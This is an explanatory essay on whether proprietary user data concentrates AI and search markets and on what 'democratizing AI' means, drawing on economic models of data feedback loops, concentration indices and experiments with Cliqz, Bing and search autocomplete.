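# Whether AI Development Is Concentrated in Companies with Large Proprietary Data, and What "Democratizing AI" Means in Practice

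## The 2015 claim about data, and four meanings of "democratizing AI"

In the mid-2010s many people in the technology industry expected a handful of large internet companies to lead in artificial intelligence (AI), because those companies held the most data about what people do online. "Democratizing AI" is the usual name for the opposite aim of spreading the technology, the money it earns or control over it to many more people. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with this kind of aim. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted its founders' wish for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

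The claim about data appeared in Fortune's coverage of the same event. *Here's Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported that Google, Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu each trained their algorithms on huge pools of data, and that people feared these companies were luring away all the talent in the field. None of them wanted to throw data away, since any of it might be useful for training later. Sam Altman, then a co-chair of OpenAI, told Fortune that the laboratory's researchers would have data from the carmaker Tesla, and perhaps from the start-ups in Y Combinator, the programme he ran. He added that the internet offered plenty of public data sets. In hindsight, that remark matters more than the offer from Tesla, because a laboratory can collect public data without having any users.

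Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu's research arm, gave a reason for the claim in a 2016 article, which The Enterprisers Project republished as *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Now*. Leading researchers publish their ideas and often their code, so a good team could probably reproduce another team's software within a year or two. Getting another company's data is far harder, so data, unlike software, protects a business from competitors. Ng also considered talent scarce, because somebody has to fit the software to a company's own data and circumstances. By March 2017, Ng was calling talent the scarcest resource, in a talk at Stanford reported by Lynch (2017).

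Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel*, published the day OpenAI launched, instead described a field in the hands of research universities and of internet companies with "huge computing infrastructures". Data, talent and computing power could each explain the lead of Google and Facebook. Both companies had plenty of all three, so their success alone cannot show which mattered most.

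The claim also contains three statements, and each needs its own test:

- More user data makes better AI.
- The advantage compounds, because better AI attracts more users, who supply more data.
- Sharing the technology undoes the advantage.

User data are records of what people do with a service, such as searches, clicks, posts and chatbot conversations. They are one kind of proprietary data, meaning data that one organisation holds and others cannot freely obtain. A hospital's archive of scans is another kind. Testing whether more user data makes better AI would mean varying the amount of data and measuring the quality of the product. The answer may well depend on how much data the company already has, since each further unit may improve the product less than the one before (diminishing returns).

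This compounding turned a remark about engineering into a worry about monopoly. The Economist's 2017 leader *The world's most valuable resource is no longer oil, but data* described how a firm that collects more data can improve its products, which attracts more users, who generate more data. This is commonly called a data feedback loop. For it to work, the improvement has to be large enough for people to notice and change services over it, and competitors must have no other way to catch up. Ng said in the Stanford talk that some large companies launched products to gather data and made money later through a different product. That is decent evidence that companies believed in the loop, but they could have been wrong.

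Even before OpenAI existed, there was reason to doubt that sharing would reduce a company's lead. In November 2015 Google gave away TensorFlow, the software it used to build its machine-learning systems. *TensorFlow and Monetizing Intellectual Property*, an essay in the technology and business newsletter Stratechery, argued that Google gave up little by doing so, because machine learning also needs data and the infrastructure to process it, and Google was dominant in both. Outsiders could now improve the software, and a generation of engineers would grow up with Google's tools. This was an analyst's interpretation of Google's motives, with no measurements to support it, but the logic is sound. If a company shares something others could have made anyway, its lead may stay the same or even grow. However, the argument is about software, and today a company can also share a finished model.

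### How a model is made, and how others get to use it

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Most current models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. At the start of training, the weights are more or less random and the model's answers are useless. The training program shows the model an example (such as a photograph, or a passage with the next word missing), compares the model's answer with the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of these steps, the weights contain whatever the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can then run the model without the training data.

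Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of development and the resources they require. Developers first collect and filter an immense number of examples from across the internet. They then pre-train the model to give it general knowledge, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model with smaller sets of examples, people's ratings of its answers, or automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics and code. They build the model into a product, release it, and use feedback from the public to improve it. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

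User data can enter this process at two points. A company that owns a social network could use its users' posts in pre-training, and any company with a popular product can learn from user feedback after release. The 2015 claim did not distinguish between these uses, and it could be true of only one.

A competitor with few users can still benefit indirectly from the leader's data through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls distillation cheap and efficient, and notes that it can spread advanced capabilities even when the teacher's owner keeps the weights secret. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, because it needs a teacher that already exists.

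The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers the model as a service through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to send requests to the developer's computers. Every request passes through the developer, who can set the price, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further for their own purposes. The developer cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded. The download usually doesn't include the training data, so outsiders can modify the model but cannot repeat the training that produced it.

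"Open-source AI" is a stricter standard, and developers disagree about what qualifies. In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers (2026) proposed four grades. "Weights available" models can be downloaded under a licence with restrictions, for example on commercial use. "Open weights" models have no such restrictions. For "open source" models, the developer also publishes the training code and either the training data or, where it cannot legally or technically share them, a detailed description of them. In the most open grade, the developer publishes all the data as well.

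These differences affect the argument about TensorFlow. When Google released TensorFlow in 2015, it gave away a tool but kept its data and computing power. A company that releases weights gives away a product of data and computing power, but not the means to produce the next model.

### What people mean by democratizing AI

AI companies use "democratize" to mean different things. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya et al., 2023) sorts these uses into four aims.

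Democratization of use means that more people can use AI because it costs less or is easier to operate. For example, someone with little schooling or a poor command of the official language can use a free chatbot such as ChatGPT to draft a formal complaint that they might otherwise never have sent.

Democratization of development means that more people can help build AI. In the BigScience project, more than 1,000 volunteers around the world worked for a year on BLOOM, a language model for 46 languages. The project also relied on computers, funding from the French government and coordination by the start-up Hugging Face. Seger and colleagues stress that publishing a model is only one of many ways to involve more people in development.

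Democratization of profits means a wider distribution of the money that AI companies earn. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a company would bind itself in advance to give away part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a large fraction of the world's economic output, such as 1%. World output is above $100 trillion, so the clause would take effect only if a company made more than $1 trillion of profit in a year, far more than any company has earned.

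Democratizing governance gives more people influence over decisions about AI, including whether to release a model at all. One method is the citizens' assembly, in which organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts and interested parties, deliberate, and make recommendations. Meta has run national and international trials of this kind on difficult policy questions.

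Wider use, development and profits are all forms of wider access. Governance is about how people reach decisions, and a fair procedure can lead to less access, as with speed limits and prescription drugs, so democratizing governance can conflict with the other three. Seger, in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratization”?*, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI let anyone download and modify. The company's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, justified the release as an alternative to having an unelected central body control a powerful technology. But the release was itself a major decision that Stability AI made on everyone's behalf, about a system that can produce art but also damaging fake pictures of real people. It made the development of AI more democratic, but not its governance. A free chatbot raises a milder form of the same problem, since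 millions of people can use it while one company decides what it will answer, what the better version costs and when an old version disappears.

The meanings can also conflict in the opposite direction. An AI tool for discovering drugs is useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, but others could use it to find toxins, so an assembly might reasonably vote to restrict it to a few laboratories. Few people would then use the tool, though patients everywhere could still benefit from the medicines.

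Seger and colleagues conclude that governance should take precedence, because wider access is good only if the people it affects want it. Their argument is persuasive for a decision within one democratic country but harder to apply to a model that people download all over the world, and they acknowledge that existing democratic institutions don't extend beyond the borders of democratic societies. OpenAI's founding sentence is ambiguous. "Broadly and evenly distributed" could refer to use or to development, and the sentence doesn't specify who should judge whether AI is distributed "safely".

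### The levels at which AI can be concentrated

Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations hold most of a market or most of the control. It has to be described for a specific level of AI, because AI depends on chips, data centres, models, applications, and decisions about all of these.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared several levels on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use. If firm *i* has a share *sᵢ* of the market, then

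HHI = 10,000 × Σ *sᵢ*²

A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. United States agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The last column below shows this calculation for Akimitsu's figures, which are as of July 2026.

| Market | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
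|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models (the most capable ones) | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three together | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu reports that one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that do the calculations. Akimitsu gives no index for them, but that share alone implies an index of at least 7,400.

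The figure for models is the weakest in the table. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and covers a single day in July. It excludes people who use a chatbot on its maker's own website, so it is poor evidence about the consumer market. The index also depends on whether models are grouped by organisation or by country. When Akimitsu grouped frontier models by the organisation that released them, the index for 2025 was only about 490. By country, it was about 5,539 in provisional figures for 2026, because nearly all the developers are in the United States or China.

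Market shares at a single level also don't show which companies operate at several levels. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted relationships between about 9,700 organisations from over 13,000 public documents. Google had the most ties, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. When they ranked organisations by how far up the supply chain they were, the chipmaker TSMC came first. The search began from 36 model developers, which favours companies close to those developers, but the two rankings still suggest that the best-connected companies are not the ones the rest of the chain depends on most.

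A market can thus be open at one level and closed at another. For example, thousands of small companies may compete to sell applications that all call the same closed model through its API. Even a developer with only 19% of the use of frontier models makes all the decisions about its own model, unless it has handed some of them to others.

The 2015 claim concerns models and applications, because user data accumulate there. Akimitsu's scores are far higher for chip packaging, the machines that print chips, and some of the minerals the industry needs, such as gallium, where China accounts for about 99% of primary production. User data do not explain any of these positions.

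## How user data could make a leading company's AI stronger

The case that user data keep the leaders ahead in models and applications depends on the data feedback loop. With Google Maps, for example, drivers' phones show how fast traffic is moving, this improves the predicted travel times, and better predictions give other drivers a reason to use Google Maps. But any of these steps can fail, and *Is knowledge power?* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) gives examples of how.

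The first step requires data that suit the task and that competitors can't easily get elsewhere. Google has vast archives of emails and calendars, but the founder of x.ai, a start-up that made software for arranging meetings, said Google had no useful data for this task because its archives didn't show how people reply when a software agent proposes a time. The founder had an interest in playing down the threat from Google, but the point is plausible. VAAK, a Tokyo start-up, used 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage to train software to spot shoplifters. The footage was useful, but other start-ups could get similar footage. TikTok is in a stronger position, because nobody else has a good substitute for its records of what its users like to watch.

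The data then have to improve the product in a way that people care about. A television can record everything its owner watches, but most buyers care more about the picture than about recommendations. A smart thermostat soon has little left to learn about its owner's preferences, which helps explain why Nest, the first company to sell one, now has serious competitors. In driving, by contrast, the rare cases matter most. A system for avoiding collisions may reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of data and need far more to reach 99.99%, but that improvement can decide whether it is safe to use. The data also have to stay relevant long enough to be worth having.

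Finally, the improvement has to win customers before competitors copy it. If a software company learns from its users which layout works best, a competitor can see the new layout and imitate it without any data. A company that uses call recordings to match its staff to difficult customers is harder to copy because outsiders can't see what it changed.

### The arithmetic of the loop

Suppose that each new user leads, through better data, to *k* further users. If a company gains 10 users, they bring in 10*k* more, who bring in 10*k*² more, and so on. When *k* is below 1, the total is

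10 + 10*k* + 10*k*² + … = 10/(1 − *k*)

With *k* at 0.1, the first 10 users grow to about 11, so the company has a feedback loop but it hardly matters. With *k* at 0.8, they grow to 50. With *k* at 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until the company has nobody left to attract.

The value of *k* is the product of three numbers, one for each step: the data each user generates, the quality each unit of data adds, and the users each unit of quality attracts. Halving all three reduces *k* from 0.8 to 0.1, so modest weaknesses at several steps can together make a powerful loop trivial.

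Diminishing returns also reduce *k* as a company grows. A common way to describe them is

quality = *a* + *b* · ln(*n*)

where *n* is the amount of data and *a* and *b* are constants. Every doubling of the data adds the same amount of quality, about 0.69*b*. If *b* is 10, going from one million users' data to two million adds about 7 points, and so does going from 500 million to a billion, although that takes 500 times as many new users. One more user adds only *b*/*n*. So if each point of quality always attracts the same number of people, a company with *k* at 0.8 when it has a million users will have *k* at 0.08 when it has ten million.

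Smaller competitors won't necessarily catch up. On the same curve, a company with ten times as much data as its competitor is ahead by *b* · ln(10), or 23 points, whether the competitor has a thousand users or a hundred million. The competitor catches up only if quality reaches a ceiling, people stop noticing the difference, or it finds another way to improve its product.

### When a company with less data can win

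In Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, an incumbent (the company already in the market) and an entrant compete on price in one period after another. The value of each product is *s*, its value without any customer data, plus *f*(*N*), the value the company has added by learning from *N* earlier periods of sales. All customers have the same tastes, so one company wins all of them in each period. The entrant wins every period if its basic product is better by at least Δ, that is, if *s*(E) − *s*(I) ≥ Δ, where

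Δ = (1 − δ) · Σ δʲ · [*f*ᵢ(*N*ᵢ + *j*) − *f*ₑ(*N*ₑ + *j*)], summed over *j* = 0, 1, 2, …

The subscripts *i* and *e* stand for the incumbent and the entrant, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that companies and customers give to the next period relative to this one. Δ is a weighted average of the incumbent's current and future lead in learning, with each company's learning calculated as if it won every period from now on. Δ therefore depends on what each company can still learn as well as what it already knows.

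Suppose the incumbent has finished learning and its data add 10 to the value of its product. The entrant has no data, but its better algorithm would let it add 4 per period, up to a total of 16. If δ is 0.9, Δ is about −2.4, so the entrant wins even with a slightly worse basic product. If δ is 0.5, Δ is 6.25, so the entrant needs a much better basic product to win.

The entrant survives the early periods by selling below cost, in effect paying customers to help it learn. This matters for AI because many search engines and chatbots are free. Hagiu and Wright point out that if all prices were fixed at zero, customers would compare only the current products. In the example, the entrant would then need an advantage of 10 no matter how patient everyone was. A free service could still compete in other ways, such as showing fewer advertisements, but these options are more limited than price cuts.

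Better technology can help either the incumbent or the entrant, depending on how much data they have. Learning often follows an S-shaped curve, in which data don't improve a company's AI until it has some minimum amount, then improve it a lot, and then improve it only a little. If both companies are below the minimum, an advance that lowers it helps the incumbent, which is closer to reaching it. If both are on the steep part of the curve, an advance that reduces the data needed to reach the flat part at the top helps the entrant, because the incumbent stays ahead for less time.

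The companies described so far learn from all their customers together, as Google Maps does. Hagiu and Wright call this across-user learning. It can protect an incumbent in competing for both existing and new customers, as long as more data keep improving the product beyond the level the entrant can reach. In within-user learning, the company learns about each customer only from that customer's own data, as a thermostat does. The same formula determines which company wins, but *N* now counts that one customer's past purchases. A customer who has used neither product has *N* = 0 for both companies, so the incumbent's data on other people give it no lead. Within-user learning therefore helps the incumbent keep existing customers, who would have to train a new product from scratch, but doesn't help it win new ones.

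An incumbent is best protected when its product learns both from each user's own data and across users. A product is hard to leave once it has learned a person's tastes, so people want to choose the one that will improve most, which is the one they expect others to choose. If everyone expects everyone else to stay with the incumbent, it can win with a worse product. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably benefits from this, although switching to Microsoft's Bing is free. Schäfer and Sapi found some support for this combined effect in Yahoo's search data, where more data on each person made learning across people more efficient.

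### Why a market might tip to one company

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, user data make it cheaper to improve the product further. Two companies take turns to invest in quality, and users, who pay nothing, go to the better product or to the one that suits their tastes. For a company that had a share *D* of the market in the previous period, raising quality by *x* costs

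γ*x*²/2 + α*x*(1 − *D*)

where γ is the general difficulty of innovation and α is the importance of user data. If α is 0.4, a company with 90% of the market pays a penalty of 0.04 per unit of improvement, while a company with 10% pays 0.36. The leader can therefore afford to improve its product more, which increases its market share and lowers its costs again.

Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that the market tips from almost any starting position, meaning that one company captures all the demand. They measure the initial difference in quality on a scale where both companies have some users if the value is between −1 and 1. The range of starting differences from which neither company captures the whole market within *T* periods is shorter than 2/(1 + α/2γ)^(*T*/2). If α is 0.4 and γ is 1, this range is shorter than 0.13 for 30 periods, or about 6% of the scale, and practically zero for 100 periods.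 If α is at least 0.5, the losing company never regains any users after the market tips.

Innovation then slows or stops. The trailing company knows that the leader could match any improvement at lower cost, so it doesn't try, and the leader doesn't need to spend on innovation either. The leader still collects data, but the data mainly serve to deter competitors. Even a newcomer with better technology may fail. Unless its costs are much lower than the leader's, it has to capture more than half the market with its first investment.

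Dominance can also spread from one market to another. If data from one market reduce the cost of innovation in a second, a company that dominates the first has a reason to enter the second and a good chance of taking it over. People feared something close to this about Google and Facebook in 2015. But it depends on the data being useful in the new market, and x.ai's founder denied that Google's emails were.

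The result rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that quality has no ceiling. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that the smaller company could catch up if there were a ceiling. The second is that each additional point of market share lowers the cost of innovation by the same amount, however large the company already is, so the model leaves out diminishing returns to data. The model is best read as describing what happens if data stay valuable at any scale.

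### Data that lose value over time

Old data never expire in Hagiu and Wright's model, while in Prüfer and Schottmüller's only the previous period's data count. Halaburda, Markovich and Yehezkel (2026), in *When does quality beat data?*, take a position in between, with data that keep a fraction *r* of their value from one period to the next. The incumbent starts with a stock of data *D*, and the entrant has none but offers a basic product that is better by *q*. Both services are free, and users differ in which one suits them, with *t* measuring how strong those tastes are. The incumbent gains users over time if the benefit users get from each unit of data is above

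*q*/*D* + *t*(1 − *r*)

and the entrant gains users if the benefit is below it. With *q* = 0.1, *D* = 0.5, *t* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.7.

The table shows what their equations imply on either side of it.

| Benefit from data | Entrant's share in period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Eventual winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 41% | 44% | 49% | 56% | Entrant |
| 0.75 | 32.5% | 25% | 10% | 0% | Incumbent |

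In the first row, the incumbent begins with a clear majority but loses its entire market share by the eighth period. Each change in market share is about 1.4 times the previous one in the first row and 2 times in the second, so both loops have *k* above 1. The first loop favours the entrant. A strong feedback loop can therefore destroy a leader's position as well as protect it, and a large market share today is weak evidence about who will win.

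The entrant benefits if data lose value faster. Lowering *r* from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9. Stronger differences in taste also help the entrant, because some users prefer its service even while the incumbent has more data. However, companies in this model can't invest in improving basic quality, which is the main thing they do in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model. If the incumbent could copy the entrant's better design, that advantage might not last long enough to matter.

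### What sharing user data would change

The models also help to test the idea that sharing undoes the leader's advantage, although they concern sharing user data, not publishing software or weights. Halaburda and colleagues compare two policies. If the incumbent has to hand over its initial data once, the company with the better basic product gains users and, where data matter enough, takes the whole market. If both companies have to share all their data in every period, both survive, and with the numbers above the entrant settles at 55% of the market. Halaburda and colleagues consider this second policy extreme and possibly impractical, partly because of privacy and security.

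Continuous sharing also stops the tipping in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, since both companies then innovate at the same cost. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that sharing could raise or lower overall welfare, because two companies pay for innovation instead of one, but in their numerical results it raises welfare when user data are important enough.

The main objection to requiring companies to share data is that they will behave differently if they expect it. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to offer low prices now, and for some differences in quality, customers lose more from the weaker price competition than they gain later. *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms* (Cong and Mayer, 2023) finds a similar problem with data collection. Each company can rely on the other's data, so both invest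 less in gathering their own, and the sharing rule can reduce the data available to them.

Voluntary sharing can reduce competition too. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* models a small specialist giving its data to a large technology company that has entered its market. The large company can use the data to improve its products, including those in its original market, so it benefits when the specialist sells more. It therefore competes less aggressively with the specialist. Both companies gain, but their customers may be worse off.

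### Whether user data are a barrier to entry

Sceptics accept that data can improve a product but deny that this creates a special barrier. *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (Varian, 2019), written while Varian was Google's chief economist, argues that data have diminishing returns like any other input. Companies can also get data in many ways, such as buying them, collecting them from websites or paying people to label examples. Google had no suitable data when it began working on speech recognition, so it launched a telephone directory that people could search by voice and learned from millions of requests. Varian also notes that one company's use of data, unlike its use of oil, doesn't stop another company from using the same data.

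These are good reasons to doubt that data alone guarantee a lead, but each has limits. A company can refuse to share its data even though sharing wouldn't use them up. Google could create a data set by launching a free service, but a start-up might struggle to attract millions of callers. Varian's best example is ImageNet, a competition to recognise objects in photographs, in which error rates fell for years while the number of training images stayed the same. This shows that algorithms, hardware and expertise can bring large improvements, but because the number of images didn't change, it can't show how much additional images would have helped.

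Manne and Auer make a more fundamental objection in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, published by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that is sceptical of most antitrust intervention in technology. They argue that if a company uses data to make its product better or cheaper, calling the data a barrier to entry amounts to calling competition a barrier. They also think that having enough data matters far more than having the most. An earlier ICLE comment (2019) relies on the economist George Stigler's definition of a barrier as a cost that newcomers have to bear but existing companies did not. Most successful internet companies started with little or no data and gathered it by operating, so a newcomer's need to do the same is not a barrier under this definition.

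This is a reasonable argument about whether a company has done anything wrong, but a lead earned fairly can still be permanent. Prüfer and Schottmüller's reply addresses whether others can catch up. In ordinary learning by doing, such as building aircraft, a manufacturer's costs fall with experience until they approach a minimum. A smaller manufacturer that keeps selling aircraft eventually gets there too, and can get there faster by hiring the leader's engineers. A competitor that hired Google's engineers would not get Google's user data, and if quality has no ceiling, the leader can keep improving while others try to catch up.

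Both sides cite Google's victory over Yahoo. Manne and Auer treat it as proof that a better product can beat a company with more users and more data. Prüfer and Schottmüller observe that Yahoo was sorting websites by hand in the 1990s, and that Google began to use records of people's clicks in 2001 and led the market by 2003. On their account, Google beat a company that wasn't using the feedback loop, so its victory is weak evidence of how easily anyone could beat Google afterwards. That depends on how much worse a search engine becomes with, say, a tenth of the leader's data, and whether its users notice the difference.

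## How much extra user data improves search and other services

Researchers have measured the value of user data best in search. A search engine records what each person types (the query) and which result they click. When someone else types the same query, the search engine can use these click-and-query data to decide what to show first. Clicks are a rough measure of quality because people are more likely to click on results that look useful.

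The best way to test how much user data improves search is to change only the amount of data and keep the queries, the algorithm and the index (the database of web pages that a search engine looks through) the same. Comparing different search engines doesn't isolate the effect of data. If Google gives better results than a small competitor, the reason could be its data, its algorithm or its index. Comparing common queries with rare ones has a similar problem, since rare queries may be harder to answer.

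### An experiment on a small search engine

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind at Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. Cliqz's browser and browser extension recorded its users' searches on every search engine, including Google. In April 2020, Cliqz sorted one week of German users' queries into five groups by popularity, and the researchers drew 1,000 queries at random from each.

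| Group of queries | Average searches per query that week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Least popular 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

Cliqz then produced results for these queries with all its click records and with 11 smaller amounts, down to 0.1%. To imitate a company with half the data, for example, it halved the number of clicks recorded for each page and rounded down. Everything else in the search engine stayed the same. About 560 online workers and two research assistants rated the top five results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale. They also rated Google's and Bing's results for the same queries, without knowing which search engine had produced which results.

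For the three most popular groups of queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and the assessors found them about as good as Google's. For the two rarest groups, which made up 74% of searches, the results were much worse and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. On average, the assessors ranked Google first, Bing second and Cliqz a distant third, which was also the order of their market shares.

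The researchers checked these ratings by counting how many of Cliqz's top five results also appeared in Google's top five, and found the same pattern. But the overlap levelled off at about 65% even for the most popular queries, so two search engines can give equally good answers with different pages.

This is strong evidence that a lack of data caused at least part of Cliqz's weakness on rare queries. It doesn't show whether Cliqz could have matched Google with more data, because Cliqz had no more to add. Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts of data, and retraining would probably have made the results even worse. But the rounding tends to overstate the effect of having less data. At 50%, it deletes the record of every page with a single click, while a company that really had half the data would still have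 about half of those records.

The 74% figure also depends on how many people are searching. A query that Cliqz's users typed once in a week may reach Google thousands of times. A 2017 study by He and colleagues of several hundred billion searches on two large search engines found that popular queries accounted for most searches. A larger company therefore lacks data for fewer searches, and should gain less from receiving more data.

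### What Google's data would add to Bing

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used internal logs from Microsoft's Bing, the second-largest search engine in the United States. They measured how the click-through rate (how often people click on the results they see) rose for queries that were new to Bing as it collected more data. Each doubling of the data raised the rate by the same amount. They estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

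Allcott and colleagues warn that this part of their work requires strong assumptions and is more speculative than the rest. The prediction holds only if Google's data would be as useful to Bing as more of Bing's own. They also disclose ties to both companies. Three of the five researchers previously worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the logs. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, has been a litigation consultant for Google and a member of a research group that Microsoft funded. These interests don't all favour the same conclusion, since a finding that Google's data has little value helps Google in court. However, outsiders can't readily repeat the analysis because Bing's logs are private.

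*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment in China that found an effect of similar size for a different kind of help. The experiment took place at a large technology company whose app includes a search engine, though not the country's leading one. As a person typed, the company's algorithm suggested ways to complete the query, choosing from its own suggestions and others obtained through the market leader's API. For 108 days, the company randomly assigned more than 2.3 million users either to this usual arrangement or to a version without the leader's suggestions.

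Without them, people clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often in relative terms. Bing's estimated gain from Google's data, also relative, is about 5.5%. The effect on the search results was smaller. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10% change in clicks on suggestions changes clicks on the top result by 1.85%, so the 4.6% fall implies about 0.9% fewer clicks on the top result.

The loss also shrank over time, from 8.1–9% in the first three weeks to 3.6–4.5% in the last three or four. It was smaller for queries on which the company had gathered more searches of its own. Lei and colleagues therefore suspect that relying on the leader had slowed the company's own learning, though their evidence for this is only suggestive. Their explanation is close to the objection that data sharing weakens the incentive to collect data. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the leader's data from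 that of its algorithm, because the leader supplied finished suggestions instead of the records behind them.

Older data may matter less than its volume suggests. Yahoo and Microsoft at one time cut how long they kept data on individuals to 90 days, and Chiou and Tucker, cited by Lei and colleagues, found no change in how often users clicked.

### Whether better results attract users

Allcott and colleagues also studied how people choose between search engines, in an experiment with 2,354 desktop search users in the United States. A browser extension recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. At the start, 96% of them used Google for most of their searches. The researchers gave a control group no treatment and randomly assigned everyone else to one of three treatments.

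| Treatment | What the researchers did | What Google users did |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted as their default and helped them set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Switch bonus | Paid people to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose | 58% switched for $10, and 33% of those later chose to keep Bing |
| Default change | Paid people $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and Bing's market share among them was still 46% after two months |

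When the researchers made choosing a search engine easy, too few Google users chose Bing to suggest that they had preferred it all along. But many people who tried Bing for two weeks liked it more than they had expected. Among those who chose to keep it, 66% said it was better than they had thought, and 57% said they had got used to it. Bing users had much less to learn about Google. The default therefore protects Google mainly by keeping most people from trying other search engines.

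Inattention also matters. Of the people who still used Bing long after their two days were over, 38% said they preferred it, but 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive. The effort of changing the setting had almost no effect on people who were paying attention.

The most direct test of whether quality affects people's choice of search engine involved the people who were paid $10 to use Bing for two weeks. For some of them, the browser extension reversed the order of Bing's unpaid results, putting the best ones at the bottom of the page. These people noticed that the results were less relevant, but Bing's market share was only 3.4 percentage points lower than with the normal order. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 9 points. Even 9 points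 would be a modest response to such a large drop in quality. The court in the American case against Google found similar evidence in Google's internal experiments, which suggested that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

Allcott and colleagues then used these results to build a model and simulate different policies. Removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality would raise Bing's market share from 11% to 24%. Giving Bing all of Google's click-and-query data would not change its share substantially, even after allowing for the feedback loop. The loop's *k* is small because each unit of data adds little to Bing's quality and each unit of quality attracts few users.

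Making Bing the default in every browser would raise its market share much more, by 39 percentage points. But the average consumer would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would fail to switch back. Showing a choice screen when people first install Google's Chrome browser, as the European Union requires, would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 points. The most promising option in the simulations was to start everyone on Bing and show a choice screen after they had some experience with it. Google's share would then fall by 15 points, and consumers would be about as well off as before.

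These estimates apply to desktop computers, and changing search engines may be harder on a phone. The participants were also richer and better educated than the average American. Two weeks may be too short to show how a slow decline in quality would damage a company's reputation. The experiment is therefore better evidence about why people stay with Google today than about what would happen if Google neglected its search engine for ten years.

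### Why the results seem to conflict

Klein and colleagues conclude that sharing user data is necessary for competition in search, though probably not sufficient. Allcott and colleagues conclude that sharing it would barely affect the market. Much of this disagreement arises because they studied different companies.

Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*, a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, cites a court finding that Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Bing does in 17 years. Google therefore collects about 16 times as much user data as Bing, a difference of four doublings. If four doublings add 1.3 percentage points to Bing's click-through rate, each one adds about a third of a point. Cliqz had far less data than Bing. On the same curve, a search engine with a thousandth of Bing's data would need about ten doublings to match Bing and another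 four to match Google, for a gain of about 4.5 points. The same curve can therefore give a small gain for Bing and a much larger one for an entrant, although nobody has shown that it holds for such a small company.

An average can also hide a large improvement in a minority of searches. Klein and colleagues measured rare queries separately, whereas the estimate for Bing is a single figure. If all of Bing's gain came from a quarter of its searches, the click-through rate on those would rise by about 5 percentage points. People who often search for obscure things might notice the change even if most people did not.

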